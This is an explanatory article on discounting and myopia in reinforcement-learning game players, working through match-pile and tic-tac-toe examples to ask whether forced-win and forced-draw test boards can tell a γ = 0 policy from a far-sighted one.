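# Can forced-win and forced-draw tests tell a myopic game policy from a far-sighted one?

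## Rewards, returns and forced results in games

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. Board games have long been a popular testing ground because their rules are exact and their results are undisputed. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives its move in each position of the game. A myopic policy maximises the reward of the next move alone, while a far-sighted one also takes later rewards into account. A forced-win or forced-draw test checks whether the program finds the right move in a position where only one move secures a win, or a draw, several moves later.

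Some AI safety researchers consider short-sightedness a safety property, because a system that ignores later rewards has no reason to try to secure them. A trained program is usually a neural network, which consists of many adjustable numbers. Nobody can simply read the program's aim from those numbers, so its moves are the obvious place to look for evidence of it.

### Rewards and returns

A position is everything about the state of a game that affects what can still happen. The arrangement of the pieces is most of it but seldom all. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) also counted whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because the rules make each of these matter. A move takes the game from one position to another. A policy chooses a move in each position.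 It can be a table with an entry for every position or a network that computes the choice, and it may involve chance, giving a probability for each legal move.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the game, with later ones scaled down. The scaling comes from the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. If r₀ is the reward of the present move, r₁ that of the next step and so on, the return is

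r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

which is the form that Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use for a process without a fixed end. With γ = 0.9, a win worth 1 that arrives two steps later is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 now. (Textbooks that number the rewards from 1 write each exponent one lower and get the same result.)

When γ is 0, every term of the return after the first vanishes, so the player is myopic. When γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Between these values, a smaller γ makes the player more short-sighted. Suppose one move gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing immediately and 10 two steps later. The second move has a return of 10γ², which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.32. A player with γ = 0.2 therefore takes the immediate reward, even though its objective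 (the reward function and discount factor together) includes later rewards.

Most board games that researchers set up for training give rewards very rarely. *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) describes the standard scheme of 0 for every position before the end, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports the same scoring of finished games for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A designer could also reward captures, but the program might then learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. Under the sparse scheme, every move that doesn't end the game earns 0, so a player that maximises only the next reward has no reason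 to prefer one of these moves to another.

### Working back from the end

A game tree shows every way a game can continue from the current position. Each legal move is a branch from that position, each reply is a branch from the move before it, and so on until the game ends. One layer of branches is a ply, which is one move by one player. Chess players count two plies, one by each side, as one move. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, which gives roughly 1,000 ways for each side to move once and some 10¹²⁰ ways to play a 40-move game. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Tic-tac-toe has at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, few enough for a computer to check easily.

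In a game of that size one can label the whole tree from the bottom up, a procedure that game programmers call retrograde analysis. The rules of the game settle the labels of the finished positions. For the rest, Considine (2024), in *Compressed Game Solving*, gives a rule in terms of sets, which comes down to this:

- a position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent;
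- it is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent;
- if neither rule ever applies, it is drawn.

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. An empty pile is lost for the player to move, because the other player has just taken the last match. A pile of one or two is won, because the player to move can take every match. Three is lost, because the player to move must leave one or two, and the opponent wins from either. Four and five are won, because the player to move can leave three. Six is lost again, and so is every further multiple of three.

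This game has no draws. Neither does the miniature Chinese checkers, played on a four-by-four grid with three pieces a side, for which Ahmad and colleagues had complete labels. The first player wins 154,726 of its legal positions and loses the same number. In tic-tac-toe, a full board without a line is a draw, and so is every earlier position from which the player to move can force a draw but not a win.

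A player has a forced win when they can secure a win whatever the opponent replies. In a game that must end, this holds exactly when the position is won for that player. The player needs one good move at each of their own turns and an answer to every possible reply. A forced draw is the same guarantee for a draw. In a drawn position, both players have a forced draw and neither has a forced win. One wrong move can lose the guarantee. With five matches in the pile, taking two keeps the forced win, while taking one leaves four and gives the opponent a forced win.

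Shannon, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern, pointed out that every chess position must be a forced win, draw or loss, but nobody has a practical way of finding out which in general. Connect Four, however, has been solved. Its players drop discs into an upright grid seven columns wide and six high, and the first to line up four wins. Specialists had believed a complete look-up table of its positions to be infeasible, but Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced one in 47 hours on a single processor core. The program generated all the positions that can arise at each ply, then worked backwards from the full boards at ply 42 to the empty grid. The table takes up 89.6 GB. By combining it with a search, Böck confirmed that the first player can force a win in 41 plies by opening in the centre.

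A test needs labels for positions that good play would avoid as well as those it would reach. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish two senses of "solved". A game is weakly solved, as checkers is, when someone has a strategy that secures the right result from the starting position. It is strongly solved, as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are, when someone has such a strategy for every legal position. In a strongly solved game, a tester can set up any legal position and know which moves keep its result.

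### Value and greedy choice

A label settles who can win. A value also depends on how soon, and on who is playing. The value of a position under some policy is the return to expect from that position if play continues by that policy. The value of a move is the return to expect if the player makes that move first and follows the policy afterwards. When both sides play as well as possible, the values satisfy a simple equation, which Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write from the point of view of whoever is to move:

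V(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s, a) − γV(s′) ]

Here s is the position, R(s, a) the reward of move a, and s′ the position that follows. The minus sign is there because s′ belongs to the opponent, whose gain is the player's loss. Each ply costs one factor of γ. For the pile of matches, with 1 for taking the last match and γ = 0.9, the equation gives these numbers:

| Matches left | Label for the player to move | Value | Best move |
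|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | 1 | take one |
| 2 | won | 1 | take two |
| 3 | lost | −0.9 | either |
| 4 | won | 0.81 | take one |
| 5 | won | 0.81 | take two |
| 6 | lost | −0.729 | either |

With five matches left, taking two leaves three, a position worth −0.9 to the opponent, so the move is worth 0 − 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.81. Taking one leaves four, which is worth 0.81 to the opponent, so that move is worth −0.729. The 0.81 is the value calculated earlier for a win that arrives two plies after the present move.

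For any γ above 0, the sign of the value agrees with the label. When γ is below 1, the size of the value shrinks with distance from the end of the game. In a perfect game of Connect Four, the winning disc lands 40 plies after the opening move, and 0.9⁴⁰ is about 0.015, which is still more than a draw's value of 0. Discounting therefore favours quick wins and slow losses. At γ = 1 that preference disappears, and the value is the label written as a number.

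A greedy player takes the option with the highest score at the present step, so its choice depends on what the score is. A player that is greedy by reward compares only the rewards of its possible next moves. With two matches left, it takes both, because that gives a reward of 1 and taking one gives 0. With five left, both moves give 0, so its tie-breaking rule, perhaps a coin flip, decides the game. A player that is greedy by value takes two of the five, because that move has a value of 0.81 and taking one has a value of −0.729.

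Greedy choice by value is therefore far-sighted, even though it looks only one move ahead. Shannon described in 1950 how a machine with a function that returns +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one could play perfectly by trying each legal move and choosing the one with the highest result. By then somebody had already built such a machine for Nim, a game played with several piles of matches.

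For harder games the values have to be estimated, but the same method still works fairly well. Boige and colleagues trained networks to estimate the values of positions and let them play greedily by value, with at most seven network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a seven-by-seven board. Their opponent was an AlphaZero-style program that used 512 simulations per move. On a scale from −1 (every game lost) to +1 (every game won), the greedy player scored −0.09 at Connect Four, nearly level, and +0.38 at Hex. It did less well at the larger games of Othello and nine-by-nine Go, where it remained weaker than a published program that used 200 simulations per move.

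### Self-play and the opponent

Nobody can label the full game tree of chess or Go, so programs for such games have to learn their estimates from play, usually against themselves (self-play). AlphaZero started by playing random moves. At every turn, for both sides, it used its network to guide a search through simulated continuations and picked a move based on the result. After each game, the training procedure compared the outcome (−1, 0 or +1) with the network's prediction at each position and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

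Boige and colleagues trained their network without search and without waiting for the end of the game. For each position the program reached, it computed the right-hand side of the equation above with the current network and trained the network to output that value. In Connect Four and Hex, it played a random move 30 per cent of the time to reach a wider range of positions. As training continues, results spread back from the ends of games towards the opening, much as labels do in retrograde analysis, but here they are approximate and cover mainly the sort of position that the program reaches.

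The general theory of reinforcement learning mostly describes a single learner and its environment, meaning everything that the learner does not control. A two-player game fits this picture if the opponent counts as part of the environment. After each of the learner's moves, the environment returns the position that follows the opponent's reply. Values then depend on the opponent. Three matches is a lost position, worth −0.9 against perfect play. Against an opponent who picks at random, taking one match leaves two, and half the time the opponent takes only one of them and the learner wins. The value is then ½ × (−0.9) + ½ × 0.81 = −0.045, slightly worse than a draw. The position is still labelled "lost", because the label depends on what the opponent could do. In self-play the environment also changes, since the opponent improves whenever the learner does.

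Treating the opponent's reply as part of the environment also makes each step span two plies. The forced win from five matches then comes one step after the first move instead of two, so it is worth 0.9 instead of 0.81. A loss caused by the opponent's reply falls in the same step as the move that allowed it, so even a myopic player has a reason to avoid it.

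## Four things "myopic" can mean

So far "myopic" has meant that γ is 0, as it does in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Other people use the word differently. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post on AI safety, uses it for a system that doesn't plan ahead, and a chess commentator who calls a move short-sighted is probably just complaining about the move. It is easy to run these claims together, because the most obvious kind of short-sighted player fits all of them. But a game program can fit one and not the others, so it helps to keep four senses apart:

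- A player has a myopic objective when its choices maximise the reward of the next step and later rewards have no weight (γ = 0).
- A player has had myopic training when the training procedure strengthened or weakened each move according to that move's immediate reward only.
- A player does no look-ahead when it doesn't work out later moves and replies while choosing the present move.
- A player's moves look short-sighted when they take a small gain now at the cost of a larger one later, or miss a forced win altogether.

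### Cases that separate them

A player can play for the result of the whole game without looking ahead. Suppose somebody has worked out the value of every move in the game with the pile of matches and written the values in a table. At each turn, the player looks up its legal moves and makes the one with the highest value. It doesn't consider any replies, because whoever filled in the table did that before the game began. With a table like this for Connect Four, the player would win every game in which it moved first.

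Chess has too many positions for a table, but a trained network can do a similar job less accurately. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict the chance of winning after each legal move. The correct answers came from Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine that does search. Their player simply makes the move with the highest prediction. In fast online games against humans, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which they call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label goes too far, since the same player had a rating of only 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. It is a strong player either way, and nobody wrote a search into it. (The network might still do something like look-ahead inside its layers, which is a question for people who study the inside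 of networks.)

Myopic training can produce far-sighted play, as it did with the same network. Ruoss and colleagues shuffled 15.3 billion labelled moves and scored each prediction on its own, so the network did not learn from games as sequences, and nothing that happened later in a game could change the score. Information about the rest of the game came through Stockfish's estimates of who will win. This was supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples, and there was no reward. But a trainer could do nearly the same thing with rewards by immediately rewarding each move with its Stockfish estimate and setting γ to 0. Myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning either. The LCDT post cites Krueger and colleagues for the finding that short-term rewards and a discount factor of 0 don't remove every incentive for non-myopic behaviour.

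A program can look ahead without having a far-sighted objective. James Gillogly wrote a chess program called Tech at Carnegie Mellon University in 1970. In *The technology chess program*, he describes a brute-force search that doesn't discard any moves in advance. It scores the positions at the end of the search by material alone, that is, by which pieces each side still has, and breaks ties with a limited look at other features of the position. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Tech was runner-up in the North American computer chess championships of 1971 and 1972, so its look-ahead was useful, but it was aimed at capturing pieces. Suppose a program of this type searches five plies deep. One line wins a rook on ply three, and another gives up a knight and forces checkmate on ply nine. The program chooses the rook. Its objective isn't quite the γ = 0 kind, because a capture on ply five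 counts as much as one on ply one, but it gives no weight to anything after ply five.

A player with a far-sighted objective can also play short-sightedly because it hasn't learned enough. Suppose a program learns the values for the pile of matches using the same update as Boige and colleagues, with γ = 0.99 and all estimates starting at 0. After one pass over the piles, the piles of one and two have the value 1 and every larger pile still has 0. With five matches left, the program picks at random between leaving four and leaving three, because both have the value 0. A player with γ = 0 does the same. After a second pass, still with γ = 0.99, the pile of three has its correct value of −0.99 and the program takes two.

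Sometimes a policy's moves look aimless because its objective values a late win as highly as an early one, as γ = 1 does. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues turned every such report into a 100 per cent chance of winning. In one game, their smallest network could have forced mate in three moves but played a move that forced it in five. An onlooker might well conclude that the network couldn't see the win. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch from one winning plan to another on each turn, and it sometimes drew or even lost games that it had practically won. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent.

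### The immediate reward of what?

A player that "maximises immediate reward" can behave differently depending on what the reward is. The table below shows three players at the pile of matches, all with γ = 0 and each ply counted as one step.

| Reward for a move | Four matches left | Five matches left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for taking the last match, otherwise 0 | picks at random | picks at random |
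| 1 for each match taken | takes two, which loses | takes two, which wins |
| the value of the move at γ = 0.9 | takes one, which wins | takes two, which wins |

The player whose reward is the value of the move plays perfectly because that reward already includes the move's consequences. Its objective is still as myopic as the other two players' objectives. The player that collects matches is greedy in the everyday sense and plays correctly from a pile of five by luck. A tester who tried only that pile would mistake it for a far-sighted player.

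In practice, designers give game programs rewards for intermediate gains, and a reward that tracks the chance of winning closely enough makes a γ = 0 player hard to tell from a patient one. So a claim that a player is "myopic" in the γ = 0 sense should specify the reward. In the games that matter most here, that reward is usually the final result.

### Between γ = 0 and γ = 1

Most trained programs have a γ somewhere between the extremes, and whether such a program counts as short-sighted depends on the problem. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives an example. An agent stands at one end of a corridor. It can stay and collect a tiny reward ε at every step forever, or walk H steps to the other end, earning nothing on the way, and then collect 1 at every step forever. Staying has a return of ε/(1 − γ) and walking has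 a return of γᴴ/(1 − γ), so the agent stays if ε is greater than γᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and a corridor of 10 steps, the agent walks if γ is above about 0.63. With 100 steps it needs a γ above about 0.955, and with 1,000 steps above about 0.995. An agent with γ = 0.99 would therefore stay put in the 1,000-step corridor.

A moderate γ can also make a player accept a less certain win to finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers tasks with a single goal at the end. With γ close enough to 1, the best policy takes the shortest of the routes that are most likely to succeed. With a smaller γ, it may choose a faster route that is less likely to succeed. Suppose a game player can either take a certain win five steps away or set a trap. The opponent falls for the trap 80 per cent of the time, and the player then wins on the next step. Otherwise the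 game is a draw. The certain win is worth γ⁵ and the trap 0.8γ, so the player sets the trap if γ is below about 0.946. At γ = 0.9, the certain win is worth 0.59 and the trap 0.72.

A player with a fixed horizon of k steps adds up the next k rewards in full and ignores everything after them, whereas discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. When k is 1, a fixed horizon is the same as γ = 0. With five matches left, the win comes on the third ply, so a horizon of three plies is enough to find it and a horizon of two is too short. If the horizon moves along with the player, winning now and winning at the last step inside the horizon have the same return, so the player can put off the win at every turn, rather like the network that chose the slower checkmate.

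Blackwell optimality gives one way to say how much foresight is enough. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The name comes from David Blackwell. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the case without discounting as the limit of cases with it. At least one such policy exists whenever the numbers of positions and moves are finite. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the reason:

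1. If one fixes a policy and a starting position, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the returns of two policies is then also such a ratio.
2. A ratio of polynomials is either 0 everywhere or 0 at only finitely many values of γ. So two policies that differ in return can swap places only finitely many times as γ rises from 0 to 1.
3. There are finitely many policies to compare (one can leave out those that involve chance), so there is a last swap, at some γ below 1. Whatever is optimal just above that point stays optimal all the way up.

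The range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with one policy that is optimal throughout, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes. From the start of Denis's corridor there are two segments, one where staying is optimal and one where walking is. An observer who watches the agent walk learns only that its γ lies above the boundary between them.

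Denis uses the boundary to define myopia. Let γ* be the smallest discount factor from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. Any γ below γ* is then a "myopic discount factor", and any policy that a program learns with it is a myopic policy. This captures the sense in which 0.99 is too small for the corridor of 1,000 steps. The boundary can also lie extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study two-player games in which both sides see everything but chance may play a part. They cite specially constructed games with n positions where 1/(1 − γ) at the boundary is on the order of 2 to the power n/3, so that it doubles with every three positions added. (For γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100.)

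For the pile of matches, Denis's definition has the strange result that no discount factor is myopic, not even 0. Correct play is optimal for every γ between 0 and 1, and also at γ = 0, because all moves tie wherever the player can't win at once. But at γ = 0, picking at random on five matches is optimal too, and it gives up the win in half of those games. Grand-Clément and Petrik complain that people often overlook this possibility. Their own threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, is the point above which *every* optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. For the matches it is also 0, but it applies only to γ above 0, so it correctly excludes γ = 0.

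Even with a γ on the right side of the boundary, a learning algorithm may not find the far-sighted moves, as with the half-trained match player. Denis calculated γ* for a small problem like the corridor, about 0.847, and ran a standard learning algorithm with a γ less than one part in ten billion above it. All five runs settled for the small nearby reward, after about 26 billion samples each. With γ = 0.85, all five runs found the distant reward, though they needed about 100 billion samples each. Near the boundary, the policies that take the nearby and distant rewards have almost the same return, and the algorithm was only guaranteed to give an answer within a certain tolerance. The difference in return was much smaller than that tolerance in both sets of runs, so the successful runs did better than guaranteed.

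### Which senses a test of moves can reach

A tester can directly check only whether moves look short-sighted, and only on the boards in the test. Miłosz and colleagues took a strong chess network that plays without search and trained a copy further on puzzles alone. The copy made the study's largest gains in tactics but lost roughly 260 rating points in actual play. Finding the winning move on prepared boards is evidently a narrower skill than playing well.

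A tester can in principle infer a player's objective from its moves, but only by specifying the reward and assuming that the player is competent enough for its moves to maximise something. Under those assumptions, the moves can narrow the discount factor γ to a range. If the reward isn't specified, a player that receives the value of its move as an immediate reward looks just like a player with γ = 0.9. Without the competence assumption, a half-trained player with γ = 0.99 looks like one with γ = 0.

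Two programs could make identical moves even if only one was trained myopically, so one needs the training code or a record of the rewards to tell whether a program's training was myopic.

Moves alone are not reliable evidence of look-ahead either. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles in which a player had to find the entire winning sequence. Their largest network solved 95.4 per cent without search and AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with 400 simulations per move, so nobody could tell from the scores which player was searching. Access to the program does help. When Ruoss and colleagues switched off AlphaZero's search and let its policy network choose the moves alone, it solved only 56.1 per cent. If a network has no search to switch off, the evidence has to come from inside the network.

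## The forced-win and forced-draw test on tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe suits the test because a computer can label every position and nobody can dispute which move is correct. Marivate and Marwala (2008), in *Social Learning Methods in Board Games*, prepared ten test boards, each with a single correct move, and gave each trained player one try at each board. They mainly wanted to know whether a program learns better by playing a group of other learners than by self-play, so they used the boards mostly to compare skill. They also described what they thought each kind of board reveals about what a player is trying to maximise, and their account of the hardest kind is an early form of the forced-win test.

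### The ten boards

Each player had a table with an estimated return for every move in every position. A win earned 1, a loss −1, and a draw or an unfinished game 0. The players filled in their tables with TD(λ), a learning rule that passes the result of a game back to the moves that led to it. After each step, the rule works like this:

1. It computes an error, which is the reward just received, plus γ times the estimate for what comes next, minus the estimate for the step just taken.
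2. It adds a fraction of the error to the estimate for that step. The fraction is the learning rate.
3. It also corrects the estimates for earlier steps in the same game. The correction shrinks by a factor of γλ for each step further back, where λ is a second setting between 0 and 1.

Suppose a player with a learning rate of 0.2, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9 wins its first game while its table is still full of zeros. The error at the last step is 1, so the estimate for the winning move rises to 0.2. The estimate for the step before rises by 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.171, and the one before that by about 0.146. With γ = 0, the estimate for the winning move would still rise to 0.2, but the earlier ones would stay at 0.

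Marivate and Marwala trained every player for 50,000 games, with a γ between 0.95 and 0.99, a λ between 0.9 and 1, and a learning rate between 0.2 and 0.3. The players sometimes moved at random, less often as training went on. One player learned by self-play. The others learned in groups of four, six or eight, either in a round robin, where everyone plays everyone, or in a "modified Swiss" tournament, which pairs the winners of the last round with the losers.

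The ten boards were of three kinds:

| Kind | Boards | Correct move | What it tests, according to Marivate and Marwala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | completes a line and wins at once | whether the player maximises the reward of its next move |
| Intermediate | 2 | blocks the opponent's win or forces a draw | whether the player tries to avoid a loss or a lower return |
| Hard | 3 | forces a win on a later turn | whether the player tries to maximise its future returns |

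The self-play player got 4 boards right. In the modified Swiss tournament, the best player from a group of four got 5 and the best from a group of six got 6. Marivate and Marwala rated the self-play player a beginner and the player with 6 intermediate, and found no advanced players. They also held a league in which each pair of players met 5,000 times. On average, players won more than 60 per cent of their games when they moved first. Two competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so these players were making many losing moves.

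Every player in the experiment learned to maximise a return with γ of at least 0.95. Marivate and Marwala ran no player with γ = 0, so we can't tell from their scores whether the boards distinguish myopic players from far-sighted ones. Their far-sighted players struggled with the hard boards, so failing them doesn't reliably indicate γ = 0. We have to work through some boards to see what a γ = 0 player would do.

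### A forced win

Number the cells 1 to 9 by rows. X has cells 1 and 6, O has cells 2 and 9, and it is X's turn:

```
X  O  3
4  5  X
7  8  O
```

Neither player has two marks in a line with the third cell free, so X can't win on this move and has no threat to block. The table shows what each of X's five legal moves leads to if both sides then play as well as possible. The returns count one step from each of X's turns to the next, so a win on X's next turn is worth γ.

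| X's move | What follows | Result for X | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X threatens both 5 and 7, O blocks one, and X takes the other | win | γ |
| 5 | X threatens 4 and O blocks it | draw | 0 |
| 7 | X threatens 4 and O blocks it | draw | 0 |
| 8 | X threatens nothing, and O takes 4 | draw | 0 |
| 3 | X threatens nothing, and O takes 8, which threatens both 5 and 7 | loss | −γ |

Cell 4 is the only winning move. It creates a fork, which is two winning threats at once, so O can block only one. Three of the other moves draw. Cell 3 loses because it lets O create a fork, and X cannot win before O completes one of the two lines.

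At γ = 0, every return in the table is 0, so all five moves tie, as both moves did with five matches in the pile.

A player that breaks the tie at random picks cell 4 one time in five. This is the board's chance level, the pass rate from choosing a legal move at random. Against a perfect opponent, such a player draws three times in five and loses one time in five.

For any γ above 0, the fork at cell 4 has the highest return. With γ = 0.01 the returns are 0.01 for the fork, 0 for the three drawing moves and −0.01 for cell 3. With γ = 0.99 they are 0.99, 0 and −0.99. A player that always takes the move with the highest return therefore plays 4 in both cases. Passing the test is evidence against γ = 0 but gives no information about how large γ is. To measure that, a tester has to make the player choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

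The answer also doesn't depend on having a good opponent. After the fork, X wins on the next turn whatever O does, and no move wins faster, so no other move can have a higher return against any opponent. Another move can equal it only if the opponent is certain to blunder straight away, or if γ is 1 and the opponent is certain to blunder at some point. This matters because a trained player's values reflect the opponents it has met, which may have been poor.

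### A forced draw, and the step in which a loss counts

In the second board, O has the centre instead of cell 9:

```
X  O  3
4  O  X
7  8  9
```

X again has no winning move, but O threatens to complete the middle column at 8, so X has to block there or lose on the next move. O's replies at 7 and 9 then both lead to a draw. If O takes 7, for example, it threatens to win at 3. X blocks there and threatens 9, O blocks that, and X fills the last cell. O's other two replies lose. If O takes 3, X has to block at 7, which creates a fork. If O takes 4, X can make a fork at 9.

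Whether the block tests foresight depends on which step is assigned the −1 that X receives when O replies and wins. It appears to test foresight because the loss happens only after O's reply.

If O's reply counts as part of X's step, failing to block earns −1 immediately and blocking earns 0, so a player with γ = 0 blocks. If each ply is its own step, every move X can make earns 0, and the −1 arrives one step later, discounted to −γ. With γ = 0, all five moves then tie and the player blocks one time in five.

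On the same board, with the same rewards and γ, a myopic player is either certain to pass or has to guess. A far-sighted player should block in both cases, because with γ = 0.95 a missed block reduces its return by either 1 or 0.95.

Marivate and Marwala don't say which convention they used. Marivate's 2009 dissertation, *Investigation into the effect of Social Learning in Reinforcement Learning Board Game*, reports the same experiment with many more players. In its chapter on Morabaraba, an African board game similar to nine men's morris, a step is one player's move. If the tic-tac-toe programs worked the same way, which is a guess, a loss came one step late and the blocking boards did test for γ above 0.

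The question of which step gets the loser's penalty also arises in software libraries. PettingZoo is a library of games for training several learners at once. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) point out in *PettingZoo* that a player's reward is complete only after all the others have moved. According to PettingZoo's *Basic Usage*, the reward function returns everything a player has received since it last acted. A trainer who uses that total assigns X's −1 to the step in which X failed to block. RLlib, another library, has a tic-tac-toe example that gives the winner 5 and the loser −5 when the winner moves. In the forum thread *MultiAgentEnv Delayed rewards*, a user asks how the training procedure applies the −5, since the loser didn't act in that step. The answer determines whether a player with γ = 0 learns to block.

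Terry and colleagues give an example of how much this sort of detail can matter. In *pursuit*, a popular training game, eight pursuers try to surround 30 targets. After the pursuers move, the targets move at random, and then the program checks for captures and gives rewards. A pursuer that had surrounded a target could miss the reward because of the target's next move. Terry and colleagues swapped the order of two lines of code to remove the part of the reward that came from the targets' moves, and the trained players earned 22 per cent more on average with one learning algorithm and 16 per cent more with another.

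Even when the loss falls in X's own step, a γ = 0 player learns to block only if its opponents punish missed blocks. An opponent that moves at random does this often enough. After a move other than 8, four cells are free, so the random opponent wins a quarter of the time, and the missed block has an expected reward of −0.25, which is still less than 0. Another γ = 0 player punishes missed blocks more often because it takes an immediate win whenever there is one, so two myopic players could learn to block through self-play.

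The forced-win board doesn't have this problem. O has no two marks in a line there, so it can't win on its reply whichever cell X takes, and all five moves tie at γ = 0 under either convention. A tester who doesn't know how the trainer counted losses should rely on boards like this one.

### What a γ = 0 player would have scored

With these two boards worked out, one can estimate the score of the player that Marivate and Marwala left out. Suppose that each of the ten boards has five legal moves, that the two intermediate boards need only a block, that the hard boards are like the forced win above, and that the player breaks ties at random. A fully trained player would then expect these scores:

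| Player | Easy (5) | Intermediate (2) | Hard (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves at random | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| γ = 0, loss counted one step late | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| γ = 0, loss counted in the player's own step | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| γ above 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

A myopic player would have done at least as well as the best player in the 2008 experiment. Most of its score would have come from the easy boards, which are easy to learn with γ = 0. If the table starts at zero, trying the winning move once in a position is enough to raise its estimate above those of the other moves.

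The far-sighted players often missed immediate wins. The self-play player's score of 4 means it missed at least one of the five easy boards, on which it could have won at once. Marivate later trained 100 self-play players. Most got 3 boards right, so they missed at least two of the easy ones, and the best five got 5. These scores are hard to reconcile with the conclusion, in both the paper and the dissertation, that all the players did very well on the easy boards. A typical self-play player got about one more board right than a player that moves at random.

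The players that trained in groups did better. In a group of 300 with the modified Swiss pairing, most got 4 right, just under 30 got 6, and four players got 7. Marivate found that some of the players with 7 had passed all the easy and intermediate boards and none of the hard ones. That result would be expected from a player with γ = 0 that counts a loss in its own step and guesses wrong on the hard boards, though these players had a γ of at least 0.95. The others with 7 had passed five easy boards, one intermediate and one hard. Marivate suggests calling these players advanced because they solved a hard board, but a player that guesses on three hard boards gets at least one right 49 per cent of the time.

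These scores are probably a little too high, because Marivate chose the ranges for γ, λ and the learning rate by trying self-play players on the same ten boards and keeping the ranges that gave the best results. The dissertation doesn't give the scores for the rejected settings, which might have shown how results on the hard boards change as γ falls.

The test can still be useful, but its total score mixes boards that a myopic player can solve with boards that it can't. Only the second kind gives evidence about the objective, so a tester who wants to know about γ should look at those boards alone.

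### Luck and tie-breaking

One board with five legal moves is weak evidence, since a player that guesses passes it 20 per cent of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of passing several boards is the product of the chances for each board. For boards like the forced win, that is 4 per cent for two and 0.8 per cent for three. A tester who accepts two passes out of three will pass a guessing player about 10 per cent of the time.

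The 0.8 per cent chance of passing all three boards by guessing applies to a single player chosen in advance. If 300 players all guess, two or three will pass on average. A tester who tests a large group and then studies the best player therefore needs more boards. With five boards, the expected number of lucky players among 300 falls to about 0.1.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how often far-sighted players pass. If they always pass all three boards, they are 125 times as likely to pass as a γ = 0 player that guesses. If only one in ten of them passes, as might happen with players as weak as Marivate's, they are only 12.5 times as likely to pass. That is still fairly good evidence, but a tester should know how often players with known γ pass before calculating its strength.

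All of this assumes that a myopic player guesses when several moves have the same value. Many programs instead always take the first of those moves on their list. Repeating the board a hundred times then gives either a hundred passes or none, and neither result comes from the random guessing that the calculation assumes.

On the forced-win board, a program that takes the lowest-numbered free cell plays 3 and loses. A program that prefers edge cells, in the order 2, 4, 6, 8, plays 4 and passes every time, even though it has γ = 0 and does not detect the fork it makes. If the tester happened to draw three boards on which the first free edge cell wins, this program would pass all three.

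Remnants of the starting values can also break ties. The pseudocode in Marivate and Marwala's paper starts the table with arbitrary values. With γ = 0 and no immediate reward, each visit to a move shrinks its estimate towards 0, but at a learning rate of 0.2 about 1 per cent of the starting value is left after 20 visits. These remnants are enough to rank the moves, so the player favours one for no good reason.

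The remedy is to show the player the same board in all its orientations. A tic-tac-toe board has eight versions, made up of four rotations and their mirror images, which are the same position as far as the rules are concerned. For the forced-win board, they come in pairs that have the same free cells but different winning cells:

| Free cells | Winning cell in one version | Winning cell in the other |
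|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 8 | 6 |

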